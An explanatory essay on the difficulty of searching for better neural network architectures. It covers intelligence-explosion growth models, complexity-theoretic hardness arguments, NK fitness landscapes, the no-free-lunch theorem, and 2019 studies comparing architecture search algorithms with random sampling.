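# How hard it has been to find better neural network designs

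## The question and the basic terms

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Before the learning can start, someone has to choose the network's design: how many layers of computation it has, what each layer calculates, how the layers connect and how the training will run. These choices combine into a huge number of possible designs. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) counts $10^{35}$ different networks in NASNet, a well-known set of candidate designs for recognizing images, even though NASNet varies only the small repeating blocks and keeps the overall frame fixed.

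Part of improving AI is searching for better neural network designs, and people disagree about how hard that search is. Some think better designs are so rare and well hidden that even a very capable designer might not find them in any reasonable time. They picture a needle-in-a-haystack search, in which failures give no hint where to look next. Others think the search has proved easy to make progress in, because researchers have kept finding better designs for more than a decade, often by trial and error. They picture hill-climbing, in which the searcher changes one thing at a time and keeps the change if the result improves.

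The answer bears on a forecast from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI systems already help to write the code for new systems and run experiments to improve them. One growth model that Ord discusses has a term, $\beta$, for how quickly further ideas get harder to find, and another, $\lambda$, for how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel. If AI does the research and the supply of computing power stays fixed, the model produces runaway growth only when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. The model doesn't determine the value of $\beta$, so researchers have to measure it, and it largely reflects how hard the search for better designs is.

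### The dispute

The case for intractability usually draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, treats creating a general AI as an optimization problem in which every possible program has a score for intelligence and the goal is to find a program with a high score. It conjectures that the work grows exponentially with the length of the program. Evolution poses a difficulty for this conjecture because it produced human intelligence with limited resources. The post argues that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, and that observers exist only where such luck occurred. It supports its claims by analogy with problems that computer scientists consider hard, and offers no proof.

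In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who has perfect data and any conceivable learning method, and who must produce a program that behaves like a human. They argue that this task is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every case as the cases grow. Their theorem covers the whole process of getting from data to a finished program, including both design and training.

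Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof that learning human behavior is intractable. The proof depends on requiring the learner to handle practically any pattern of data, including the output of cryptographic functions built to look random. Human behavior is far more regular. Replacing "behaving like a human" with "recognizing the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of labeled images, would make the same proof show that image recognition is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human behavior is tractable, since it might still be intractable for a reason the proof does not cover.

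The essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that hardness results usually concern the worst case and the exact best answer. For example, finding the shortest round trip through many cities is a well-known hard problem, yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Similarly, a better neural network is useful even if it is nowhere near the best one.

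A more modest pessimistic view is that progress will continue in ever smaller steps. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that the work of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% better than itself (a factor of the square root of two), and that successor could add only 19%. All the improvements after the first AI would together at most double its intelligence. The arithmetic is right, but Naam takes the square from an analogy with simulating molecules, not from measurements of AI. Gwern adds that the calculation holds computing resources fixed. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, arguing that the barriers to self-improvement through better algorithms are too high for an explosion.

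Each of the two pictures can also be right about a different part of the work. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects AI to leave the industry "supercharged at hill climbing" but doubts that it will bring new paradigms. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, he recalls that automated network design caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. He argues that the space a researcher has to search is too wide for methods that minimize a single number.

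### What the designer chooses and what training finds

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in an image network, the first layers might come to detect edges, and deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects. Nobody programs these features, because the network learns them through training. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

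The designer chooses what stays fixed during training. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's computations, so twelve layers of attention and twelve layers of convolution are different architectures. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each correction. The designer also picks the optimizer, the rule that uses errors to adjust the weights. A search's design space is the set of all combinations of these choices that it may try.

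To score a design, researchers use its validation loss, the prediction error on data held out from training. A language model has a low validation loss if, on text it never trained on, it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. White and colleagues write the search for an architecture as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

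Here $a$ is one architecture from the design space $\mathcal{A}$, and $w^*(a)$ stands for the weights that give it the lowest error on the training data. The right-hand part is training. Error changes smoothly as a weight changes, so an algorithm can calculate which way to move billions of weights at once. The left-hand part is the design search, where there is usually no such direction to calculate, because a layer either is a convolution or is not. (Some methods blend the options during the search and settle on one at the end.) The search takes a lot of computation because training is nested inside it. Measuring the validation loss of $a$ requires first finding its weights, so every new design needs a new round of training.

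The simplest way to evaluate a design is to train it and test it, but *Neural Architecture Search: A Survey* (Elsken et al., 2018) notes that the computation this requires limits how many designs anyone can explore. Researchers can reduce it by stopping a training run early and extrapolating the result, or by sharing weights among similar designs.

### Measuring an improvement

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The largest training runs probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOPs in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Almost any network improves with more compute, so a comparison of two designs means little unless both used the same amount.

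A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, network size or data grows. For example, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes and fitted a curve with a floor of 1.9, a loss that no amount of compute can get below. On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the loss above the floor by a constant factor.

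An ablation removes or reverts one component to measure what that component contributes. In one ablation, the same researchers put an older activation function (the simple fixed function inside each neuron) back into a small modern network, changed nothing else, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same validation loss.

The ratio of the two amounts is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the new method needs half as much compute as the old one, the gain is 2. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function $f(C)$ because it can change with the size of the training run. Training with the new method and compute $C/f(C)$ matches training with the old method and compute $C$.

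### Four kinds of computation

Most designs that researchers have compared use one or more of a few basic kinds of computation. One is convolution, which slides a small set of weights across an image and does the same calculation at every position. A network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere.

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what to add to the summary, what to keep and what to discard.

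At each position in a sequence, attention lets the network draw directly on other positions, in proportions it computes from the content. At the word "it", for example, a language model can draw mostly on the noun "it" refers to, even if that noun came many words earlier.

The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is a stack of layers that uses no recurrence. Each layer combines attention with a small ordinary network at each position. Most leading general-purpose AI models are Transformers.

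### Four questions inside "searchable"

When people say that the design space is or isn't searchable, they may mean any of four things. Settling one of them does little to settle the others.

Random search draws designs at random and keeps the best. If one design in twenty is good, it needs about twenty draws to find a good one, whether the space contains a thousand designs or $10^{35}$. The enormous size of a design space is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. A high share of good designs can also mislead, because much of the credit may belong to the people who defined the space. White and colleagues observe that most popular design spaces are inspired by the best networks that humans had already built. They describe a trade-off in which a small space full of hand-picked decisions is easier to search but less likely to contain anything truly new.

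A design space, together with the score of every design and a rule for which designs count as neighbors, forms a landscape. The landscape is smooth if neighboring designs have similar scores. Hill-climbing works on a smooth landscape because even a mediocre result gives information about the designs nearby. A commenter on the forum post about complexity wrote that trying every candidate in turn is the only method left when bad solutions give no information about where the good ones are. Theorists have shown that no method has an advantage over any other on a completely arbitrary problem. Real problems are seldom arbitrary, and with enough structure the size of the space can matter very little. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, simulated a self-improving search whose running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.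 The simulation covered a restricted kind of system, so it doesn't show whether the landscape of real networks has useful structure.

A search that needs a hundred trials is routine with small networks but nearly unaffordable with the largest ones. The networks in the scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and their fitted curves begin at $10^{16}$ FLOPs, one ten-billionth of the compute in the largest runs of 2025. The first stage of training for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

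Because large networks are expensive to train, researchers try out ideas on small ones and bet that the ranking will hold at full size. Sometimes the ranking holds but the size of the advantage changes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so anyone who had tested only small networks would have badly underestimated its advantage.

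Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusions from small trials. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger networks and relatively little on more data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the older advice is nearly as efficient as following the newer advice at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but less efficient at larger scales. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments.

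No single experiment answers all four questions. Which ones a study can address depends largely on how it was done, so it helps to sort the evidence by method. Comparing an algorithm with random search shows whether it gains anything from its earlier trials. A complete survey of a small design space can show directly how common good designs are and whether they are close together in that space. Neither kind of study reveals much about full-size networks, so evidence about those has to come from comparisons across a range of compute.

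## How many trials a search needs in the easiest and hardest cases

Suppose a design space consists of 60 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to connect two particular layers. Each choice doubles the number of designs, so there are $2^{60}$, or about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. A searcher could have to try 61 of them or hundreds of quadrillions, depending on how scores vary across the designs.

In the hardest case, one design is good and all the others score alike. A failure rules out one design and gives no information about the rest, so the searcher can only try the designs one by one. If the good design is equally likely to be any of the $2^{60}$, finding it takes $(2^{60}+1)/2$ trials on average, or about $5.8 \times 10^{17}$. At a million trials a second, that is about 18,000 years. A cleverer searcher would do no better, because every failure gives the same score. A problem's black-box complexity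 is the fewest trials that any method can manage if it learns about designs only by scoring them. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) surveys known bounds on it.

In the easiest case, each choice raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever the other 59 choices are. The searcher scores any design as a baseline, then changes one choice at a time, keeping each change that improves the score. After 61 trials, including the baseline, every choice is at its better setting. A 61st choice would double the number of designs but add only one trial. Real scores are noisy because training the same design from different random weights gives slightly different results, but repeating every trial 100 times would still take only 6,100 trials.

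Most real problems presumably fall between these two cases. If the 60 choices form 12 groups of five, and choices affect each other only within a group, a searcher who knows the groups can try all 32 combinations in each group separately. This takes 373 trials, including the baseline. With six groups of ten it takes 6,139 trials, and with two groups of thirty about 2.1 billion. The number of trials grows exponentially with the size of the groups, but only in proportion to the number of groups.

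### How interactions create local peaks

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed a model that covers the whole range between these extremes. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, used it to study how antibodies improve by mutation, but it applies to anything made of interacting parts. A design has $N$ parts, each in state 0 or 1. Part $i$ makes a contribution $w_i$ to the score, which depends on its own state and on the states of $K$ other parts. For each of the $2^{K+1}$ combinations of those states, the model uses a separate random number between 0 and 1 as the contribution. The score of the whole design is the average:

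$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

The smallest example has three parts, each affected by both of the others. The best of the eight designs is 100, which scores 0.83. A hill-climber that starts at 011, which scores 0.53, can change one part and reach 111 (0.70), 001 (0.50) or 010 (0.43). Only 111 is an improvement. The other two designs one change away from 111 score 0.63 and 0.40, so the climb stops there, at a local peak, which is a design better than all its neighbors but not the best overall. The climber would have to change two parts at once to get from 111 to 100, because changing either one alone lowers the score.

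When $K=0$, the parts are independent and there is a single peak. Half the parts of a random starting design are in the wrong state on average, so with 60 parts a climb takes about 30 successful steps. (A single peak doesn't guarantee a short climb in every landscape. Theorists have constructed examples in which the only uphill path winds through an exponential number of designs.)

When $K=N-1$, every part affects every other. Changing one part replaces all the contributions with new random numbers, so a design's score gives no information about its neighbors' scores. *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (Durrett and Limic, 2003) derives the expected number of peaks, which are designs that score higher than all $N$ of their neighbors. A design and its neighbors are equally likely to have the highest score, so each design has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of being a peak, and the expected number of peaks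 is $2^N/(N+1)$. For 60 parts, that is about $1.9 \times 10^{16}$.

Kauffman and Weinberger simulated climbs for values of $K$ in between. The results below are for designs with 96 parts, with the interacting parts chosen at random. Each row averages climbs on 100 landscapes. A random design scores 0.5 on average.

| Other parts affecting each part ($K$) | Steps before the climb stopped | Final score |
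|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 46.9 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 34.7 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 16.0 | 0.66 |
| 48 | 9.3 | 0.62 |
| All of them | 5.1 | 0.58 |

Climbs with a few interactions ($K=2$ or $K=8$) ended higher than climbs with none, even though they could stop at a local peak, because interactions also create better combinations. With full interaction, the climbs stopped after about five steps at designs only a little better than average.

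The number of local peaks alone is a poor measure of how hard a search is. Durrett and Limic simulated a landscape with 256 parts in which each part's contribution depended on only one other part, and it had about 70 trillion local peaks. Two random designs differ in 128 parts on average, but a typical peak differed from the best design in only 40 to 75. The peaks cluster because some parts have a setting that is better whatever their neighbors' settings are. These parts divide the problem into short stretches that a searcher can solve separately, much like the groups in the earlier example. A design that does well on most stretches must be close to the best one.

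Kauffman and Weinberger estimated $K$ for antibodies from the number of mutations an antibody goes through as it matures. That number is about six to eight, which fits the model if each site interacts with about 40 others. No comparable calculation gives a single value of $K$ for neural networks, so researchers have measured the landscapes of some small design spaces directly.

### The odds for random search

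Random search ignores neighbors, so ruggedness makes no difference to it, and only the share of good designs counts. Call that share $p$. One random draw misses the good designs with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one draw succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A search needs 59 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding a design in the top 5%, because 59 is the smallest $n$ for which the chance that every draw misses, $0.95^n$, is at most 0.05. For the top 1%, it needs 299 draws. When the fraction $p$ of designs that are good enough is small, the number is close to $3/p$, so if only one design in a trillion is good enough, the search needs about $3 \times 10^{12}$ draws.

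A design can rank in the top 5% while scoring barely above average. Suppose all the choices matter equally in the easy version of the 60-choice example. The best of 59 random draws would typically have about 39 of the 60 choices right. Changing one choice at a time gets all 60 right in 61 trials. Random search works well when good designs are common, but it can't build on small improvements.

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) points out that the formula also gives a standard for judging other methods. Suppose an algorithm tries 100 designs and the best is just inside the top 1%. The best of 100 designs drawn at random would be at least as good 63% of the time.

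### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready are better known for a theorem that people sometimes cite as proof that no general search method can work. It concerns a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores. A score function $f$ assigns a score to every design. For any two search algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, any number of trials $m$, and any sequence of observed scores $d_m^y$,

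$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

The sum covers every possible score function and weights them equally. Only trials of new designs count, so repeating a design doesn't affect an algorithm's result. Under these conditions, all algorithms have the same average performance by any measure based on the scores they observe. On average, hill-climbing does no better than random search, or even than an algorithm that moves downhill.

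The average includes every way of filling in the untested scores, so an untested design is equally likely to have any possible score, whatever the searcher has seen so far. Past trials therefore give no information about future ones.

Wolpert and Macready write that the problems a practitioner faces will certainly not be spread evenly over all possible functions. In the NK model, their theorem's conclusion holds when $K=N-1$, because every design's score is then an independent random draw. It fails when $K=0$, where hill-climbing finds the best of $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ designs in 61 trials.

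But Wolpert and Macready stress that an algorithm must suit the particular structure of a problem to benefit from it. They show that if one averages over all kinds of structure, all algorithms again perform equally well on average. So the theorem rules out a method that is best for every problem, but it can't show that the search for neural network designs is hard.

### Worst-case hardness

Complexity theory provides another kind of hardness result. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved this, and the open question is known as P versus NP.

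In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with $n$ yes-or-no inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network classify every example in a given training set correctly. If P and NP differ, every training algorithm will therefore be slow on some training sets as $n$ grows.

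Gwern's point about worst cases and exact answers applies here, since the examples that make training slow may be nothing like photographs or text. But accepting an imperfect fit doesn't always make training easier. Blum and Rivest cite Stephen Judd's earlier proof that training some networks is still NP-complete even if they need to get only two-thirds of the examples right.

The difficulty of training depends on both the network and the task, so a different design can make a hard training problem easy. Blum and Rivest considered a variant of their network with a different output neuron, which is also NP-complete to train. However, a single neuron can classify any examples that this variant can, if its inputs include the products of all pairs of the original inputs, and training that neuron is fast.

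The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P could differ from NP even if neural networks and other solvers work well on the problems people care about.

### The refuted hypothesis

Until October 2026, claims that a problem takes exponential time often rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P being different from NP. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ time, for some constant $c > 0$.

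An OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Fortnow gives the bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $m$ is the number of conditions. The algorithm brings no improvement for some other famous NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP was still open in December 2026.

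The refutation has no direct practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use.

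Anyone who argues that designing better AI must take exponential time can no longer rely on the hypothesis, or on results that assumed it, although some of those results may still be true for other reasons. Blum and Rivest's theorem never depended on the hypothesis, and neither did the number of trials needed in the hardest 60-choice case. That number would stay the same even if P equaled NP, because a fast method for NP problems needs a full description of the problem, while the searcher in that example sees only one score at a time.

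## Contests between architecture search algorithms and random sampling

In 2019, several groups compared the best-known neural architecture search algorithms with random sampling, using the same design space and the same amount of computation for both. The algorithms did only slightly better than random sampling, or no better, although they should have had an advantage because they learn from their earlier trials. Early papers in the field had seldom made this comparison fairly.

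### The first searches and their cost

The modern wave of research began at Google with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which trained one neural network to design others. The designing network, a small LSTM called the controller, describes each new network as a list of choices. For each convolutional layer, it picks the height and width of the filters, the number of filters, and which earlier layers feed into that layer. The system then builds the network, trains it on 45,000 images and measures its accuracy on another 5,000. If the accuracy is above the recent average, the system adjusts the controller's weights to make the same choices more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of right answers.

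Zoph and Le used two benchmarks that most later work adopted. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and the score is the percentage of test images the network gets wrong. Penn Treebank is a small body of English text, and the score is perplexity, the exponential of the loss per word. A perplexity of 60 means that the network's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words.

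On CIFAR-10, the controller tried 12,800 designs. The best one, after Zoph and Le widened its layers by hand, had an error of 3.65%. Two human-designed networks of the same period had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%. On Penn Treebank, 15,000 trials in a space of about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible designs led to a recurrent network with a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier one.

The image search trained 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). White and colleagues say it took two weeks, but *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports 28 days, which comes to 22,400 GPU-days.

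That second paper introduced the NASNet space, in which the search designs only a small block, or cell, that the network repeats. The search took four days on 500 GPUs. A larger network built from copies of the best cell classified 82.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. This was 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, with 28% less computation.

Both Google teams compared their controllers with random search, and both controllers did better. In the NASNet space, the controller's best design was over one percentage point more accurate than the best random one. But that comparison used networks trained for only 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and rankings can change with longer training. Zoph and colleagues noted that the gap was smaller than in the 2016 work, and concluded that their space was constructed well enough for random search to do reasonably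 well.

### How weight sharing made search cheap

Nearly all the computation went into training each candidate from scratch, and its weights were discarded after a single measurement. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which keeps the weights by building one large network that contains every candidate as a part. Each operation at each position has its own weights, so two candidates that use the same operation in the same position share them.

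ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. To train the weights, it picks a candidate for each small batch of examples and adjusts only the weights that candidate uses. To train the controller, it freezes the weights and scores each candidate on held-out examples without further training. At the end it draws several candidates from the controller, keeps the one with the best score, and trains it from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU time used by the earlier searches. Its best CIFAR-10 design had an error of 2.89%, against 2.65% for NASNet.

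Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went further and removed the controller. Instead of choosing one operation for each connection in the cell, DARTS blends all of them:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} p_o \, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the connection, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible operations, and $p_o$ is the share of operation $o$ in the mixture. Every connection starts as an equal mixture of eight options, including several convolutions and no connection at all. The numbers $\alpha_o$ vary continuously, so the algorithm can calculate which way to move them, just as ordinary training does with weights. It alternates between changing $\alpha$ to lower the validation loss and changing the weights to lower the training loss. Finally, it keeps only the strongest operations.

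DARTS avoids the nested training that made architecture search so computationally demanding by using a single training step in place of training each design to completion. However, the search scores blends of operations, which the final network doesn't contain. Four search runs on CIFAR-10 took a total of four GPU-days, and the best design had an error of 2.76%. On Penn Treebank, DARTS reached a perplexity of 55.7 in one GPU-day.

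Neither paper tested random search thoroughly. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random design in each search space. Liu and colleagues used the best of 24 random designs for images and the best of 8 for text. On average, the best of 8 random designs ranks only in the top 11% of a space, and the best of 24 in the top 4%. Even so, Liu and colleagues called random search competitive and attributed this to the design of the space.

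### Random search with an equal budget

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared two versions of random search with DARTS, using the same design spaces and about the same amount of computation.

One random search method used early stopping. It trained each random design for one epoch, kept the best quarter, trained those for four times as long, and repeated this up to a limit of 300 epochs. This let it consider more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank in 2 GPU-days and more than 700 on CIFAR-10 in 9 GPU-days.

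Li and Talwalkar's other method used shared weights but no controller. It trained the weights on a new random design for every batch, used them to score thousands of random designs, and picked the highest-scoring one. They ran this four times, trained the four selected designs from scratch, and kept the best.

| Search method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 | 2.89 |
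| ENAS, rerun with the DARTS code | 58.6 | 2.91 |
| DARTS, published result | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| DARTS, independent rerun | 55.9 | 2.78 |
| Random search, best of 8 (text) or 24 (images) | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |

The image errors for DARTS and random search are averages over ten training runs of the chosen design, while those for ENAS are single results. (The ENAS paper itself gives a perplexity of 55.8, not 56.3. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce either figure from the released code.)

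Random search with weight sharing had the lowest perplexity in the table on Penn Treebank. On CIFAR-10 it trailed the DARTS rerun by 0.07 percentage points, or seven images in a test set of 10,000. Early stopping alone closed most of the gap between random sampling and architecture search that the small baselines had suggested. None of these searches beat the best human design on Penn Treebank, an LSTM with an improved output layer, which had a perplexity of 54.4. A searched cell could presumably use that output layer too.

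The results varied a good deal from run to run. When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with weight sharing on Penn Treebank with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5. Six runs on CIFAR-10 gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, averaging 2.92%. The figure in the table was the best of the six, so DARTS probably has a small advantage on images. The ranking of designs could also change during training. Of four designs that DARTS produced, the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600.

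With the default DARTS settings, random search produced four image designs with an average error of 3.45%, compared with 2.94% for the designs from DARTS. It became competitive on images only after Li and Talwalkar trained the shared weights for longer, enlarged the network and scored more designs. On text, it matched DARTS without any tuning.

Li and Talwalkar then checked 12 architecture search papers published at leading conferences since 2018. Six had released their search code and seven the code for evaluating the final design, but none had released the random seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the 12 exactly. Exact reproduction is a strict standard, and a result can be right without meeting it. The DARTS rerun, for example, came within 0.02 percentage points of the published image error. But most of the papers reported only their best design, presumably from a single search, and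 differences between methods were often no larger than differences between seeds.

### Searched designs against the average design

Two other groups compared the design a search algorithm chose with an even weaker baseline, a typical design from the same space, which anyone can get with one random draw.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran each algorithm ten times and compared the results with ten random designs. On Penn Treebank, the random designs had an average validation perplexity of 60.1. ENAS averaged 59.9, DARTS 60.6, and NAO 62.0, which was significantly worse than random. The best cell in the experiment was a random one. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged about 96.5% accuracy and the three algorithms 96.6% to 96.9%. ENAS and NAO beat the random designs on images too consistently to be chance, but by less than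 half a percentage point.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight algorithms on five image datasets. For each combination, they ran eight searches, drew eight random designs from the algorithm's search space, and trained all 16 designs the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched designs were less accurate on average than the random ones. The differences ranged from 3.4% worse to 2.9% better. On CIFAR-10, the designs ENAS found were 0.01% better than the random ones, although Pham and colleagues had reported an error of 3.54% for their searched cells and 6.77% for their one random pair of cells.

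On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight algorithms beat the random designs at least slightly, but results on the other four datasets were more mixed. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be because most of the algorithms' inventors had tuned them on CIFAR-10. None of the inventors had reported how long the tuning took.

### Weak algorithms or good neighborhoods

The algorithms may have tied with random sampling because they were bad at finding the good designs or because nearly every design in the space was good, and the evidence supports both explanations.

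Weight sharing was a serious weakness. Yu and colleagues reduced the space of recurrent networks to 32 designs and trained each one ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then compared the true ranking with the ranking from shared weights, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was −0.004 for the recurrent networks and 0.195 in a space of convolutional networks. At 0.195, the ranking from shared weights was right about which of two designs was better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

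A search algorithm can hardly learn from scores as noisy as those produced by weight sharing. When Yu and colleagues trained the algorithms without weight sharing in the convolutional space, the algorithms beat random sampling by a significant margin. So the designs in that space did differ in ways an algorithm could learn from, but weight sharing had obscured those differences.

*Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also found that shared weights rank designs too poorly to identify a good one reliably. An earlier study by Bender and colleagues found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, but it trained the shared weights differently and checked only a small sample of designs.

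The design spaces were also full of good designs. Yang and colleagues drew 214 random designs from the roughly $10^{18}$ in the DARTS space and trained them all fully on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. The published DARTS result is equivalent to 97.24%. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one random design in six would do at least as well.

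A sample of 214 designs has a 95% chance of including at least one member of any group that makes up 1.4% of the space. Designs with accuracy below 96.18% or above 97.56% are therefore probably rare. But even a millionth of this space would be a trillion designs, so it could still contain much better ones.

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the search space worse by replacing its efficient operations with cruder ones, including very large convolutions. The average accuracy of 56 designs drawn from this space was only 0.18 percentage points lower. The way the hand-designed frame connects the operations seems to matter more than which operations the search picks. The training recipe mattered even more. Switching from the plainest recipe to the most elaborate one raised accuracy by over three percentage points, while the best search algorithm beat random sampling by 0.69 points on CIFAR-10.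 One of eight random designs trained with the best recipe reached 98.15% accuracy, a quarter of a percentage point below the record at the time.

When designs are this close in accuracy, noise can easily reorder them. Training 32 designs again with a different seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.48. Changing the number of stacked cells moved some designs by up to 18 places. This is a particular problem for DARTS, which searches with 8 cells and builds the final network with 20.

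In at least one search space, though, small changes hurt performance. When Pham and colleagues randomly replaced activation functions in their best recurrent cell, perplexity rose by up to 3 points for swaps between the two functions the cell already used and by up to 8 for swaps to other functions.

### How people narrow a design space

If the search spaces were already good, it was because people had designed them well. Zoph and colleagues picked the 13 operations in the NASNet space because those operations were common in earlier human-designed networks. The cells, the way they were stacked and the training recipe also came from years of human trial and error.

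In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook studied this narrowing directly by comparing populations of designs instead of individual winners. They started with a space of about $10^{18}$ possible convolutional networks, trained a random sample of 500 for ten epochs each, and measured the distribution of their errors. Then they added a design rule, trained a new sample that followed it, and compared the two distributions. Making all the stages of a network share certain settings hardly changed the distribution, but requiring each stage to be at least as wide as the one before improved it. After several such rules, the remaining space, called RegNet, had a few hundred million designs and a better distribution of errors than the original.

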